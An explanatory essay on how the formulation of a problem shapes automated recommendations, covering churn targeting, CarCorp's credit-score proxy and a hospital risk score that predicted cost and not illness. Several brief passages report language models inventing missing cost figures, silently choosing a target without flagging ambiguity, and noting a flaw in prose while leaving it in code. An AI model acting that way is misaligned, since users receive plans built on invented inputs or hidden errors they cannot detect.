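# How problem formulation shapes the usefulness of AI-generated recommendations

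## What it means to formulate a problem for an automated system

Formulating a problem means turning an aim or a worry into a definite question that a system can answer, with a stated goal, a set of options and some limits. Every recommendation from an automated system depends on a formulation, even if nobody wrote it down. A credit score, a computer-made school timetable and a chatbot's business advice each answer a question, and the answer helps only to the extent that the question matches what the person needed. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) observe in *Let's Have a Conversation* that in practical projects, choosing the right problem to model is often harder than solving the model.

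Some writers use the term more narrowly. For Newman-Griffis (2024), in *AI Thinking*, problem formulation means mapping an application to a known type of task that already has established methods. This takes skill, but it begins after somebody has decided what the application is for, and the broader sense includes that decision.

### One worry, three questions

Take a phone company whose managers ask, "How do we stop losing customers?" The company has records of contracts, usage and departures, and of how customers reacted to an earlier discount campaign. An analyst could give an automated system any of these questions:

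- **The risk question:** which customers are most likely to leave?
- **The response question:** whose chance of leaving would a discount reduce the most?
- **The profit question:** which discounts, to which customers, would earn the company the most?

Suppose the records give the estimates below for four customers (the figures are invented). A discount costs the company £20 whether or not it works.

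| Customer | Chance of leaving, no discount | Chance of leaving, with discount | Profit if the customer stays | Expected gain from the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed up | 90% | 88% | £600 | −£8 |
| Bargain hunter | 50% | 20% | £100 | +£10 |
| Business account | 30% | 15% | £1,000 | +£130 |
| Content | 10% | 20% | £800 | −£100 |

The last column is the drop in the chance of leaving, times the profit from staying, minus the £20. For the business account that is 0.15 × £1,000 − £20 = £130.

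If the company can afford only one discount, it goes to the fed-up customer under the risk question, the bargain hunter under the response question, and the business account under the profit question. Each recommendation correctly answers its question, and all three come from the same table. If the company can afford two discounts, the response and profit questions both select the bargain hunter and the business account, so a different formulation does not always change the outcome. The risk question still puts the fed-up customer first. Ranking by risk also provides no cutoff, so the list continues down to the content customer, whom the discount makes more likely to leave.

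Much of the research on customer loss, or churn, has addressed the risk question of who is likely to leave. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) argues that too much effort goes into prediction and that the best targets are people who are both at risk and likely to change their minds. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) also argues against targeting high-risk customers by default. The plan to predict who will leave and offer them incentives is familiar enough to be a textbook exercise. *Appendix B. Another Sample Proposal*, in O'Reilly's *Data Science for Business*, presents it as a consultancy's pitch to a phone company and asks readers to find the flaws. The plan probably appeals partly because it needs only a record of who left. Answering the response question of who would stay because of an offer also requires evidence of what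 customers do with and without one, ideally from a campaign that withheld it from a random group.

Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, objected to both the risk question and the response question because both ignore how much more some customers add to a campaign's profit than others. A partial remedy is to weight risk by the money at stake. *Beyond Churn* (2026), which deals with bank customers who move their balances elsewhere, ranks them by predicted probability times predicted amount, so a 60% chance of losing a large balance can outrank a 95% chance of losing a small one. This is clearly better than ranking by risk alone, but it would still put the fed-up customer in the table first, at 0.9 × £600 = £540 against £300 for the business account, because the score doesn't include whether an offer would work. *Beyond Churn* leaves that, and the cost of the offer,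 as later extensions.

### The parts of a decision problem

A fully formulated decision problem has four parts, and the profit question shows all of them.

The *options* are the actions the system may choose among, here "discount" and "no discount" for each customer. A system cannot recommend an action outside its options, however sensible. Ascarza and colleagues describe two phone customers at equally high risk. One has a two-year-old handset and would be better served by a new phone, while the other pays heavy charges for exceeding a plan's limits and would be better served by a cheaper plan. If the analyst lists only discounts, the system cannot recommend either remedy.

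The *objective function* is the formula that gives every possible solution a score. An optimiser is any procedure that searches many possible solutions for the one with the highest score. In the example, the score is the sum of the expected gains. Each solution must have a single score. *OptiMind* (2025), a project on translating written problems into mathematical ones, found a benchmark problem about placing facilities at both minimum cost and maximum coverage. These aims conflict, so there is no best answer until someone says how much coverage is worth how much money.

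A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, whatever its score. "One discount only" is a constraint, as would be a rule that no customer may pay more than a neighbour on the same plan. People are often unsure whether to make something they want a constraint or part of the objective. An optimiser will give up anything in the objective for a large enough gain in something else, but it will never break a constraint.

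The remaining part is *beliefs about consequences*, or what will probably happen under each option. The table shows these beliefs as two columns of percentages, and a forecast of who will leave supplies only one of them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices. Developers build and test most automated decision systems there as prediction problems, but an institution that uses one is changing a policy, and an accurate forecast may not improve people's outcomes. The paper adds that institutions often use forecasts to ration a scarce service when increasing the supply might do more good. In such cases, the larger supply was missing from the options.

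Probabilities alone are not enough to make a recommendation. In *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1990) imagine an expert system that puts a patient's chance of syphilis at 1%. A program that considers only likelihoods will probably not mention the disease. Yet penicillin has minimal side effects and untreated syphilis is severe, so a doctor should at least consider it. Heckerman and Horvitz proposed computing, for each pairing of a disease and a treatment, the lowest probability at which the treatment is worthwhile. That threshold depends on how bad the outcomes are, and improving diagnostic accuracy does not provide that information.

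Few people state their problems in these four parts. Drossman and colleagues note that decision-makers without training in optimisation describe their goals qualitatively, and discover some of their requirements only when they see a concrete proposal. Someone has to translate their descriptions, and increasingly a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, does this. Such a model can fill gaps in a description with invented information. *OptiMind* reports that when benchmark problems left out some of the costs, OpenAI's o-series models supplied reasonable-looking figures of their own. The researchers used these figures to repair the questions after checking them by hand, but a manager who received a plan based on invented costs might never find out.

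### Target variables and proxies

A predictive system's *target variable* is the measurable quantity it predicts. For the risk question, the target variable is departure, which a phone company can observe directly because customers cancel their contracts. An online shop's customers simply stop coming, so the shop has to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it wants to know, and it usually chooses inactivity.

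How well a proxy works depends on details that are easy to overlook. Ascarza and colleagues compare two customers who both last bought six months ago, one of whom normally buys once a year and the other every month. A six-month gap is normal for the yearly buyer but unusual for the monthly one. Ascarza and colleagues suggest dividing the time since the last purchase by the customer's usual gap between purchases, and treating any result above 1 as a warning. The yearly buyer scores 0.5 and the monthly buyer scores 6. This ratio is a better proxy but still a proxy, and it needs enough past purchases to establish the customer's usual gap.

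Proxies can also mislead when a firm aggregates them across customers. Ascarza and colleagues describe a company with 500 loyal customers, of whom 70% stay each year, and 500 fickle ones, of whom 20% stay. In the first year the company keeps 450 of its 1,000 customers, or 45%. Because most of the fickle customers have left, the rate rises the next year and reaches about 70% within five years, even though no customer has become more loyal. Managers who used the overall rate to measure loyalty would mistake a change in the mix of customers for an increase in loyalty.

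### Ambiguous questions and misspecified ones

A problem is ill-posed if a correct answer to it may still be useless. Such a problem can have either of two faults, and each needs a different fix.

A question is *ambiguous* when it has several reasonable readings that lead to different answers. "Losing customers" could mean people who cancel, people who keep an account but never use it, or people who drop one of the firm's products and keep another, like the player in Ascarza and colleagues' example who tires of one online game and moves to another from the same company. An analyst who counts cancellations and an analyst who counts idle accounts will produce different lists, and neither has made an error. Ambiguity is separate from difficulty. Aneesh Sajan, in INFORMS's *Making Sense of Ambiguity in Applied Analytics* (2026), points out that many hard problems are complex but clear, because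 everyone knows the goal and only reaching it is difficult.

A question is *misspecified* when it is definite but leaves out or misstates something the asker cares about. "Which customers have the highest probability of cancelling within 90 days?" has one reading and a checkable answer. But it is misspecified as a guide to spending the discount budget, because it leaves out whether a discount would change a customer's decision to cancel.

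The formula for the profit question can have the same fault, although the question looks safer. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) sets out the usual ingredients of a retention campaign's profit: the value of a customer who stays, the cost of contacting customers, and the cost of the incentive, which the firm pays only if the customer accepts. A popular version of the calculation assumed that customers with no plan to leave would never react badly to an offer. But an offer may prompt customers who had been staying out of habit to think about leaving. *Targeting customers under response-dependent costs* (2020) therefore added a separate probability for a negative reaction. Without that term, an optimiser would count the cost of targeting the content customer in the table but not the risk that the offer drives them away.

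Ambiguous questions are easier to catch than misspecified ones, because two people who compare notes will discover that they read the question differently. People can all agree on what a misspecified question means, and the system can answer it correctly. What the question left out shows up later in the results, if anyone is measuring it.

### Older accounts of the wrong problem

Statisticians named this failure before automated advisers existed. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added "giving the right answer to the wrong problem" to the two kinds of error in statistics textbooks, which are seeing an effect that is not there and missing one that is. In one of his cases, a researcher telephones a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations are equal, and the friend names a standard method. Much later, the statistician learns that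 both correlations came from the same observations and shared a variable, which makes the method invalid. Kimball blamed both sides for inadequate communication, because the researcher thought the matter too small to explain in full and the statistician disliked long phone calls.

In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) tried to make the idea precise by defining the error as the chance of having solved the wrong problem. They also studied how the value of a situation changes with the way it is conceived. The customer table allows a similar, crude calculation. With one discount to give, answering the risk question loses £8 and answering the profit question gains £130, so choosing the wrong question costs £138.

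That sum assumes that profit was the right goal. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that a society with plural values has no undisputed public good, and that talk of "optimal solutions" in social policy makes no sense without severe qualifications. A phone company's owners can settle the goal by announcing that they want profit, but a school district or a court has no owner who can do that. People who dispute its decisions are often disputing how the problem was stated. If Rittel and Webber are right, some formulations cannot be correct in Mitroff and Featheringham's sense, and at best the people affected can accept them.

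Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, approached the subject from artificial intelligence and was more hopeful. He listed six features of a well-structured problem, including a definite test for any proposed solution, a way to represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between, and an accurate account of what each action does in the real world. Almost no problem has all six. Even chess falls short in practice. A best move exists in principle, but no program can compute it by brute force, so programs choose the move with the highest approximate score, which may not be the one that wins. Simon concluded that there are "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers".

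Simon observed how people handle ill-structured problems and thought a machine could work the same way, with no new kind of reasoning. An architect starts with little more than a family's needs and a budget, and discovers further requirements along the way, as when work on the heating raises the question of how cold the winters get. At any moment the architect is working on a small, fairly well-structured problem, while the whole remains ill-structured. Simon also saw the risk that some requirement never comes to mind during the design and so never constrains it, which amounts to misspecifying the problem.

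Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem, and only a fraction into solving it once it is structured. But he resisted the stronger claim that structuring is the only real work. He and Allen Newell had argued that if it were, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem.

### Three senses of "framing"

Writers on these subjects use the word "framing" for at least three things, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the others.

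It can mean *what someone asks*, as in the INFORMS article, and in this sense it is the same as problem formulation. Moving from the risk question to the profit question changes what is asked, and therefore which answer is correct.

Formulating a problem can mean *wording the question*. "How do we stop losing customers?" and "How do we keep more of our customers?" make nearly the same request. A ranking program receives neither sentence, because an analyst translates the request for it. A language model works from the sentence itself, so its answer can vary with the wording even when the aim stays the same.

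Problem formulation can also mean how someone presents the answer. "Thirty of these hundred customers will leave" and "seventy will stay" express the same forecast, but people may act on them differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

The nine cases follow roughly this order. The early ones concern what organisations asked their systems to predict or optimise. The middle ones concern how people put questions to language models and how the models interpreted those questions. The last ones concern how the wording of finished advice changes what readers do.

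## A car-finance data company: from "good leads" to credit scores

The first case also began with a company that feared losing customers. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed a project at a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor or short credit histories. Each set of details, known in the trade as a lead, contained a name, an address, employment and mortgage information, and sometimes the make of car the person wanted. In 2017 CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

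One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company for six months that year, leading two other projects. The account draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

### From quality to a score of 500

"Quality" was ambiguous. Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they settled on measuring quality by how likely a person was to get finance from the dealer who received the lead. Dealers had different approval processes, so one might accept a person whom another turned down. The first formulation was therefore a matching problem, which meant finding the dealer most likely to finance each person.

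To learn this from past cases, the data scientists needed records of whom each dealer had approved. CarCorp handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it what they had decided, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said they couldn't solve the matching problem without more of these records and urged the business team to invest in collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

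They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. A US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that made no lending decisions. Some lead suppliers included an approximate range, such as 476–525, and CarCorp had a range for about a tenth of its leads. Adding the range to the other facts about a person had already improved the company's predictions of who could get finance. The business team now wondered whether machine learning could predict the range for the other nine-tenths, making the credit score the target variable rather than one clue to a dealer's decision.

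The last change came out of data cleaning. Suppliers used different credit-score ranges. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, and another 451–500 and 501–550. A model cannot learn to sort people into categories that overlap. While a data scientist worked on reconciling the ranges, the business analysts suggested predicting only whether a person's score was above 500. Market analysis, and to some extent word of mouth, indicated that a score above 500 greatly raised a person's chance of approval. With this single threshold, most of the overlaps stopped mattering, since 376–425 and 401–450 both counted as "below 500".

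Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies". Credit scores stood in for dealers' decisions, which stood in for the ability to get finance, which stood in for quality.

### Why the 476–525 range defeated the model

The range from 476 to 525 contains 25 scores up to 500 and 25 above it. If people's scores were spread evenly across the range, labelling everyone in it "above 500" would be wrong half the time, as would "below 500". Ranges that broke at 500 would have avoided this problem, but the data scientist found too many records in 476–525 to ignore it. Leaving those records out was also a poor option, because CarCorp most wanted to find the people just above the threshold.

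The model might have failed even with exact credit scores. One business analyst described two people with the same age, income and housing payment but very different credit scores. If CarCorp's records on two people are identical, any model will give them the same prediction. The data scientist tried many ways of separating the leads in this range, and the best was slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Free tax data on incomes and house affordability did not help, perhaps because they described whole postcodes and so gave neighbours the same values. The credit bureau Experian sold other data, but the team could not find out whether they would help without buying them, and decided not to. The project stopped about two months later.

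The data scientist blamed the data. The business analyst thought that colleagues had expected "magic" and that the real problem was the population. People came to CarCorp because they had struggled to get finance, so nearly all had weak credit. In his view, people with good credit are much alike, while bad credit can come from gambling, divorce, an unstable income or thousands of other causes that the company could not record. He believed a model might distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed it to distinguish one low score from another.

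This is a sensible account of why a model could not find the 500 line, but it does not explain why CarCorp could not send dealers better leads. Passi and Barocas take the account as a sign that staff had come to understand the project in terms of its latest formulation. That seems right as far as it goes, but it rests largely on what one analyst said some months after the project was halted. In the same interview, he could still state the earlier question of whether a particular dealer would finance a particular person, but he didn't use it to explain the failure.

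### Negotiated formulations

Passi and Barocas argue that problem formulation is a "negotiated translation". People with different jobs settle it through a series of judgements, and they change it as they learn what data they have, what their methods can do and what more data would cost. CarCorp fits this account well, because the teams moved towards credit scores when dealer records were scarce, and towards the threshold when ranges overlapped. Guides to data-mining projects, by contrast, tend to place problem formulation at the start. In these guides, managers state an aim, analysts convert it into a technical task, and the conversion is good if it is faithful.

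Passi and Barocas also argue that the aim changed along with the task. Staff still talked about lead quality, but in practice the term now meant something different, with different consequences for people who wanted loans. Under the matching formulation, CarCorp could have sent a person with a credit score of 480 to whichever dealer was most likely to say yes. Under the threshold, it would have discarded that person, even if some dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. A model that learned from dealers' past decisions would also have learned their biases, while a threshold might have introduced dealers to people they had tended to overlook. Passi and Barocas report that staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

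Passi and Barocas also argue that ethical questions remain after someone has chosen the aim. Their example is an American college that splits a needy student's $20,000 scholarship into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier applicants. Each of the four then pays $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. One critic holds that such a project was wrong from its first question, and another blames the technology for suggesting it. Passi and Barocas say both critics overlook the decisions made in between, about how to measure a good student and how to weigh that against cost and diversity.

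*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) takes the stricter view that neither the data nor the algorithm determines the target. It uses the term "target substitution" for replacing a hard question with a different one that is easier to compute. By that standard, the move to credit scores was an error that a statistician should have prevented. This view conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier one, because it is a rule for good practice and the earlier one describes what people do. But following the rule would not have produced a matching model. Although data cannot show which question is worth asking, it may not be possible to answer the best question until more data is available.

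### Where the aim slipped

CarCorp could have checked at each change whether the new question still served the aim of keeping dealers.

| Change in the question | What the new question left out | A check CarCorp could have run |
|---|---|---|
| From quality to the ability to get finance | Other reasons why dealers value leads, such as having the right car in stock | Ask departing dealers why they left |
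| From the ability to get finance to dealers' past decisions | Dealers who never reported their decisions | Compare the dealers who reported with the rest |
| From dealers' decisions to credit scores | Differences between dealers | Ask whether the answer could ever favour one dealer over another |
| From score ranges to a threshold of 500 | Approvals below 500 and refusals above it | Compare approval rates on each side, where the decisions were known |

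The 500 question about credit scores was misspecified, and checking this required no data. The teams had framed the task as matching people to dealers because dealers differ. A credit score describes only the person, so once the teams adopted it, CarCorp could not use the output to decide where to send a lead.

Checking the threshold required only the few dealer decisions that CarCorp already held. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, calls this approach "bridging", in which a team predicts an easily obtained measure and tests it against the scarce, trusted one wherever it has both. One interviewee, who had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools, estimated reading ability from pupils' work in an early software lesson, then compared the estimates with the available scores.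 CarCorp had partly done this, since it knew that score ranges improved its predictions of who could get finance. This shows that credit scores were informative, but not that a cut-off at 500 would reproduce dealers' decisions.

Guerdan and colleagues also found that data scientists relaxed their standards for whether a target measured the right thing, while several kept hard limits on accuracy. They call this gradual loosening "standard erosion" and suggest that teams set minimum standards for each criterion before they start. CarCorp might have required that the target allow different answers for different dealers. That standard would have ruled out credit scores, at least as the sole target, as soon as someone proposed them.

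Stopping was clearly better than selling leads chosen by a model about as accurate as a coin flip. But the project stopped because the model was inaccurate, and that was partly luck. If the suppliers' ranges had happened to break at 500, or the Experian data had helped, the model might have looked good enough to use. CarCorp would then have discarded everyone the model placed below 500 without knowing whether this made dealers any happier.

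One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed stopped for a better reason. Their model predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease with good accuracy, but they then realised that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, while the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. The team found no workaround and dropped the project. That may have been premature, because the data scientist later came across case-control methods, a biostatistical approach suited to this constraint. Abandoning the 500 model was a good outcome for CarCorp, but abandoning the attempt to improve leads probably wasn't, because the company could still have collected the dealer records that its data scientists had asked for. Passi and Barocas do not report whether it ever did.

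### What published methods leave out

Better methods might have helped CarCorp, but the published ones are weakest at the step where it went wrong, choosing the machine-learning task. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 approaches to turning a business problem into a specification for a machine-learning system. It rates each on seven stages, from describing the problem to planning for deployment. Fifteen of the 18 list a type of task or an algorithm among their outputs, yet none gives strong guidance on choosing the task, and only four give partial guidance. One of those four automates the choice among classification algorithms but assumes that the problem is a classification problem. Another offers only broad categories such as "prediction".

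The review's first recommendation is to compare several formulations before choosing one. Existing approaches that offer several views of a problem treat them as successive steps towards a single solution. For customer churn, Trabelsi and colleagues compare predicting who will leave, predicting when they will leave, grouping similar customers, and recommending actions, which they rate as the least feasible. A similar comparison at CarCorp would have included a matching model that suited the aim but lacked data, and a threshold model that had some data but left out the dealer. Managers could then have judged whether answering the matching question was worth the effort of collecting dealer records.

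Another recommendation is to define which findings in the data should prompt a team to revisit an earlier decision. This could backfire. CarCorp's teams revised the problem when the data proved inadequate, and the revisions led them away from their aim. In the review's own example, a team with too few labelled cases considers methods that need no labels. For CarCorp, that might have meant grouping similar leads without taking dealers into account. Unless someone also compares each revision with the original aim, a team following such a rule would still drift from it, just more systematically.

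Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are untested sketches. Their ratings involve judgement, though a second rater agreed closely on a sample of six approaches. The review covers published methods, so it cannot show how often companies compare formulations informally.

Software can make the comparison faster. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets a team change what a model predicts, or for whom, and quickly train a rough version. The researchers used it with pharmacy experts to predict which home-care patients would return to hospital. The first model scored 58.5% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and one expert found its reliance on heart failure, kidney disease and cancer completely unsurprising. The team then tried a more useful question, about what drives readmission among kidney patients, and the score fell to 51%. They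 had quickly learned that this formulation was infeasible with their data, and they moved on to others.

The choice of target can matter more than fine-tuning a model. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) found in hospital data that re-weighting three reasonable targets could change the selection decision for nearly 5% of patients. Switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target could change it for only about 1% to 2%.

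Language models now make some of these choices without negotiation. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five data-science agents on tasks with two plausible target columns and instructions that did not say which to predict. The agents chose the wrong column in 39–63% of tasks, about what guessing would produce. More worryingly, they never flagged the ambiguity.

A model can also point out a problem without fixing it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models on writing code to predict, for instance, a child's risk of harm if the authorities did not step in. The records included children whom the authorities had already helped, so a predictor trained on all of them could underestimate the risk without that help. Without a hint about this, the five newest models wrote suitable code in 23% of child-welfare responses. In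 another 57%, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but left it in the code. When the instructions spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate of suitable code across the study rose to 99–100%.

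## A hospital risk score that predicted costs instead of illness

CarCorp dropped its credit-score model because it was inaccurate. American hospitals had a different problem with a commercial risk score they used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted its target variable, medical spending, about equally well for Black and White patients. But the hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed care, and at any given level of spending, Black patients were sicker than White patients.

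The extra care came through "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals ration places. By industry estimates, risk scores of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Outsiders can rarely look inside such products. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used score with access to its inputs, its predictions, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the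 study automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score used spending as a proxy for illness, and illness as a proxy for how much the programme would help, in a chain like CarCorp's. The choice looked reasonable because sicker people receive more care on average, insurers record what that care costs, and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. In the talk *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, adds that people often treat health care use and health as synonyms.

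### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Obermeyer and colleagues took Black and White patients with the same score and compared how many active chronic conditions they had in the year the score was meant to predict.

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol. Their long-term blood sugar was higher by an amount that earlier research links to a 30% difference in death rates.

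To show how the gap affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it who had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how unequal the cutoff was than as a forecast of what a better score would achieve. The simulation compared patients by how ill they turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. It also added only Black patients, although there must have been sick White patients below the cutoff too. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict illness, the Black share rose by much less.

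### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Ann sees specialists and has had a planned operation. Beth cannot easily leave work for appointments and goes to the emergency department when her symptoms get bad. Beth's care costs $1,800 a year less than Ann's. Obermeyer and colleagues found an average gap of $1,801 between Black and White patients with the same number of conditions. Carol faces the same obstacles as Beth but has a fifth condition. The other figures here are invented.

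| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted spending | Actual spending | Selected at a $10,000 cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $11,000 | $11,000 | Yes |
| Beth | 4 | $9,200 | $9,200 | No |
| Carol | 5 | $11,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

Ann gets a place and Beth does not, although they are equally ill. Carol also gets one, but she had to be sicker than Ann to reach the same score, which is the pattern in the hospital's data. Every cost forecast in the table is exactly right, so improving the algorithm's accuracy would not get Beth a place.

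Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that poverty makes care harder to reach, through transport, working hours and childcare. Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper". The second is that race may affect how patients and doctors deal with each other. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. In the spending data, less went to specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients, and more to emergency visits and dialysis.

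### Why accuracy tests missed the fault

A standard check for bias is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. If R is the score and Y the outcome, calibration requires

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The score was roughly calibrated across race when the outcome, Y, was spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When Y was illness, the same score was badly miscalibrated. In the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) presents this to economics students as a puzzle. Autor asks what could be going wrong when the score ignores race, is calibrated, and is identical for patients with identical histories, and gives the hint that students should consider what Y is.

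Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of the programme, but their share should have been larger still if places went to the sickest. They had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, against 1.2 for White patients. Their average score was also slightly higher than that of White patients. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

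This is why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, treat mismeasured targets as a separate source of bias that is harder to detect than the others. The usual tests for bias, and some of the usual repairs, rely on the target being correct. Equalised odds, a popular repair, forces an algorithm's error rates to be the same across groups. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured. To find the fault in the hospital score, somebody had to compare it with a second measure that was closer to the programme's purpose. The hospital already had such a measure in its medical records.

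### Three targets compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then examined the effect of changing the prediction target. They trained three new algorithms in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

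The table shows what each algorithm's highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target variable | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

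Each algorithm did best on its own target, but none did very badly on the others. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions lowered the share of spending captured by 4.4 percentage points and raised the share of illness captured by 4.3 points, while the share of avoidable spending barely changed. Based on these columns alone, a hospital could defend using any of the three. The algorithms differ most in the last column, where the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the third.

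The best target depends on what the programme does. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. If that is right, avoidable cost seems at least as defensible a target as a count of conditions, even though it selects fewer Black patients. Total cost is the hardest of the three to defend, because it includes every expensive treatment, even those the programme could not or should not prevent.

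Doctors made the final enrollment decisions and could have corrected the score, but they appear to have largely followed its ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In simulations, picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%. The simulations ignore some administrative reasons for enrolling or refusing a patient.

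### The trial with the manufacturer

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

The two sides then changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

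That is a large effect for one change, and it supports the researchers' view that biased targets can be fixed without new statistical techniques. But some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the trial counted conditions at each score and the new index included a prediction of health. The result also doesn't show whether the patients selected by the new score would get healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

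### Objections to replacing cost

Spending was a practical target for hospitals because insurance claims record it well, whereas health has many dimensions and no agreed measure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this, and say that building a good target takes medical knowledge and repeated experiments. But their condition-count algorithm needed no unusual data, and it was better than the cost algorithm at finding illness.

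When spending is the only available training target, a risk score can still be improved somewhat by leaving out some inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict future cost on a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

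Extra information normally helps a prediction, and past bills help an algorithm predict cost, including that Beth will cost less than Ann. Without them (and without demographic clues), the two women look identical and get the same score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show more generally that an input is better left out if, once the other inputs are known, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the real outcome, or the reverse. Checking the second correlation requires some data on the real outcome, or a defensible assumption about it.

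Diagnoses, like spending, depend on access to care. People who rarely see a doctor collect few diagnoses, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) points out that recorded diagnoses also reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources. If nobody has diagnosed Beth's kidney disease, a count of conditions ranks her below Ann again. A score based on diagnoses would therefore keep some of the old bias. Spending is still a poor target, because if Black patients are underdiagnosed, the true gap in illness is probably larger than 26.3%.

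Researchers can sometimes use patients' own reports instead of the medical record. Mullainathan describes a study of knee arthritis in which the racial gap in reported pain was 10.6 points, and still 9.7 after adjusting for severity on the standard X-ray grade. The researchers trained a model to predict patients' pain scores from the X-rays, and it detected signs in the knee that the standard grade had missed and that a model trained to imitate the grade would also have missed. These signs accounted for part of the gap, which suggests that the extra pain did not come entirely from causes outside the knee, such as stress or poorer access to medication.

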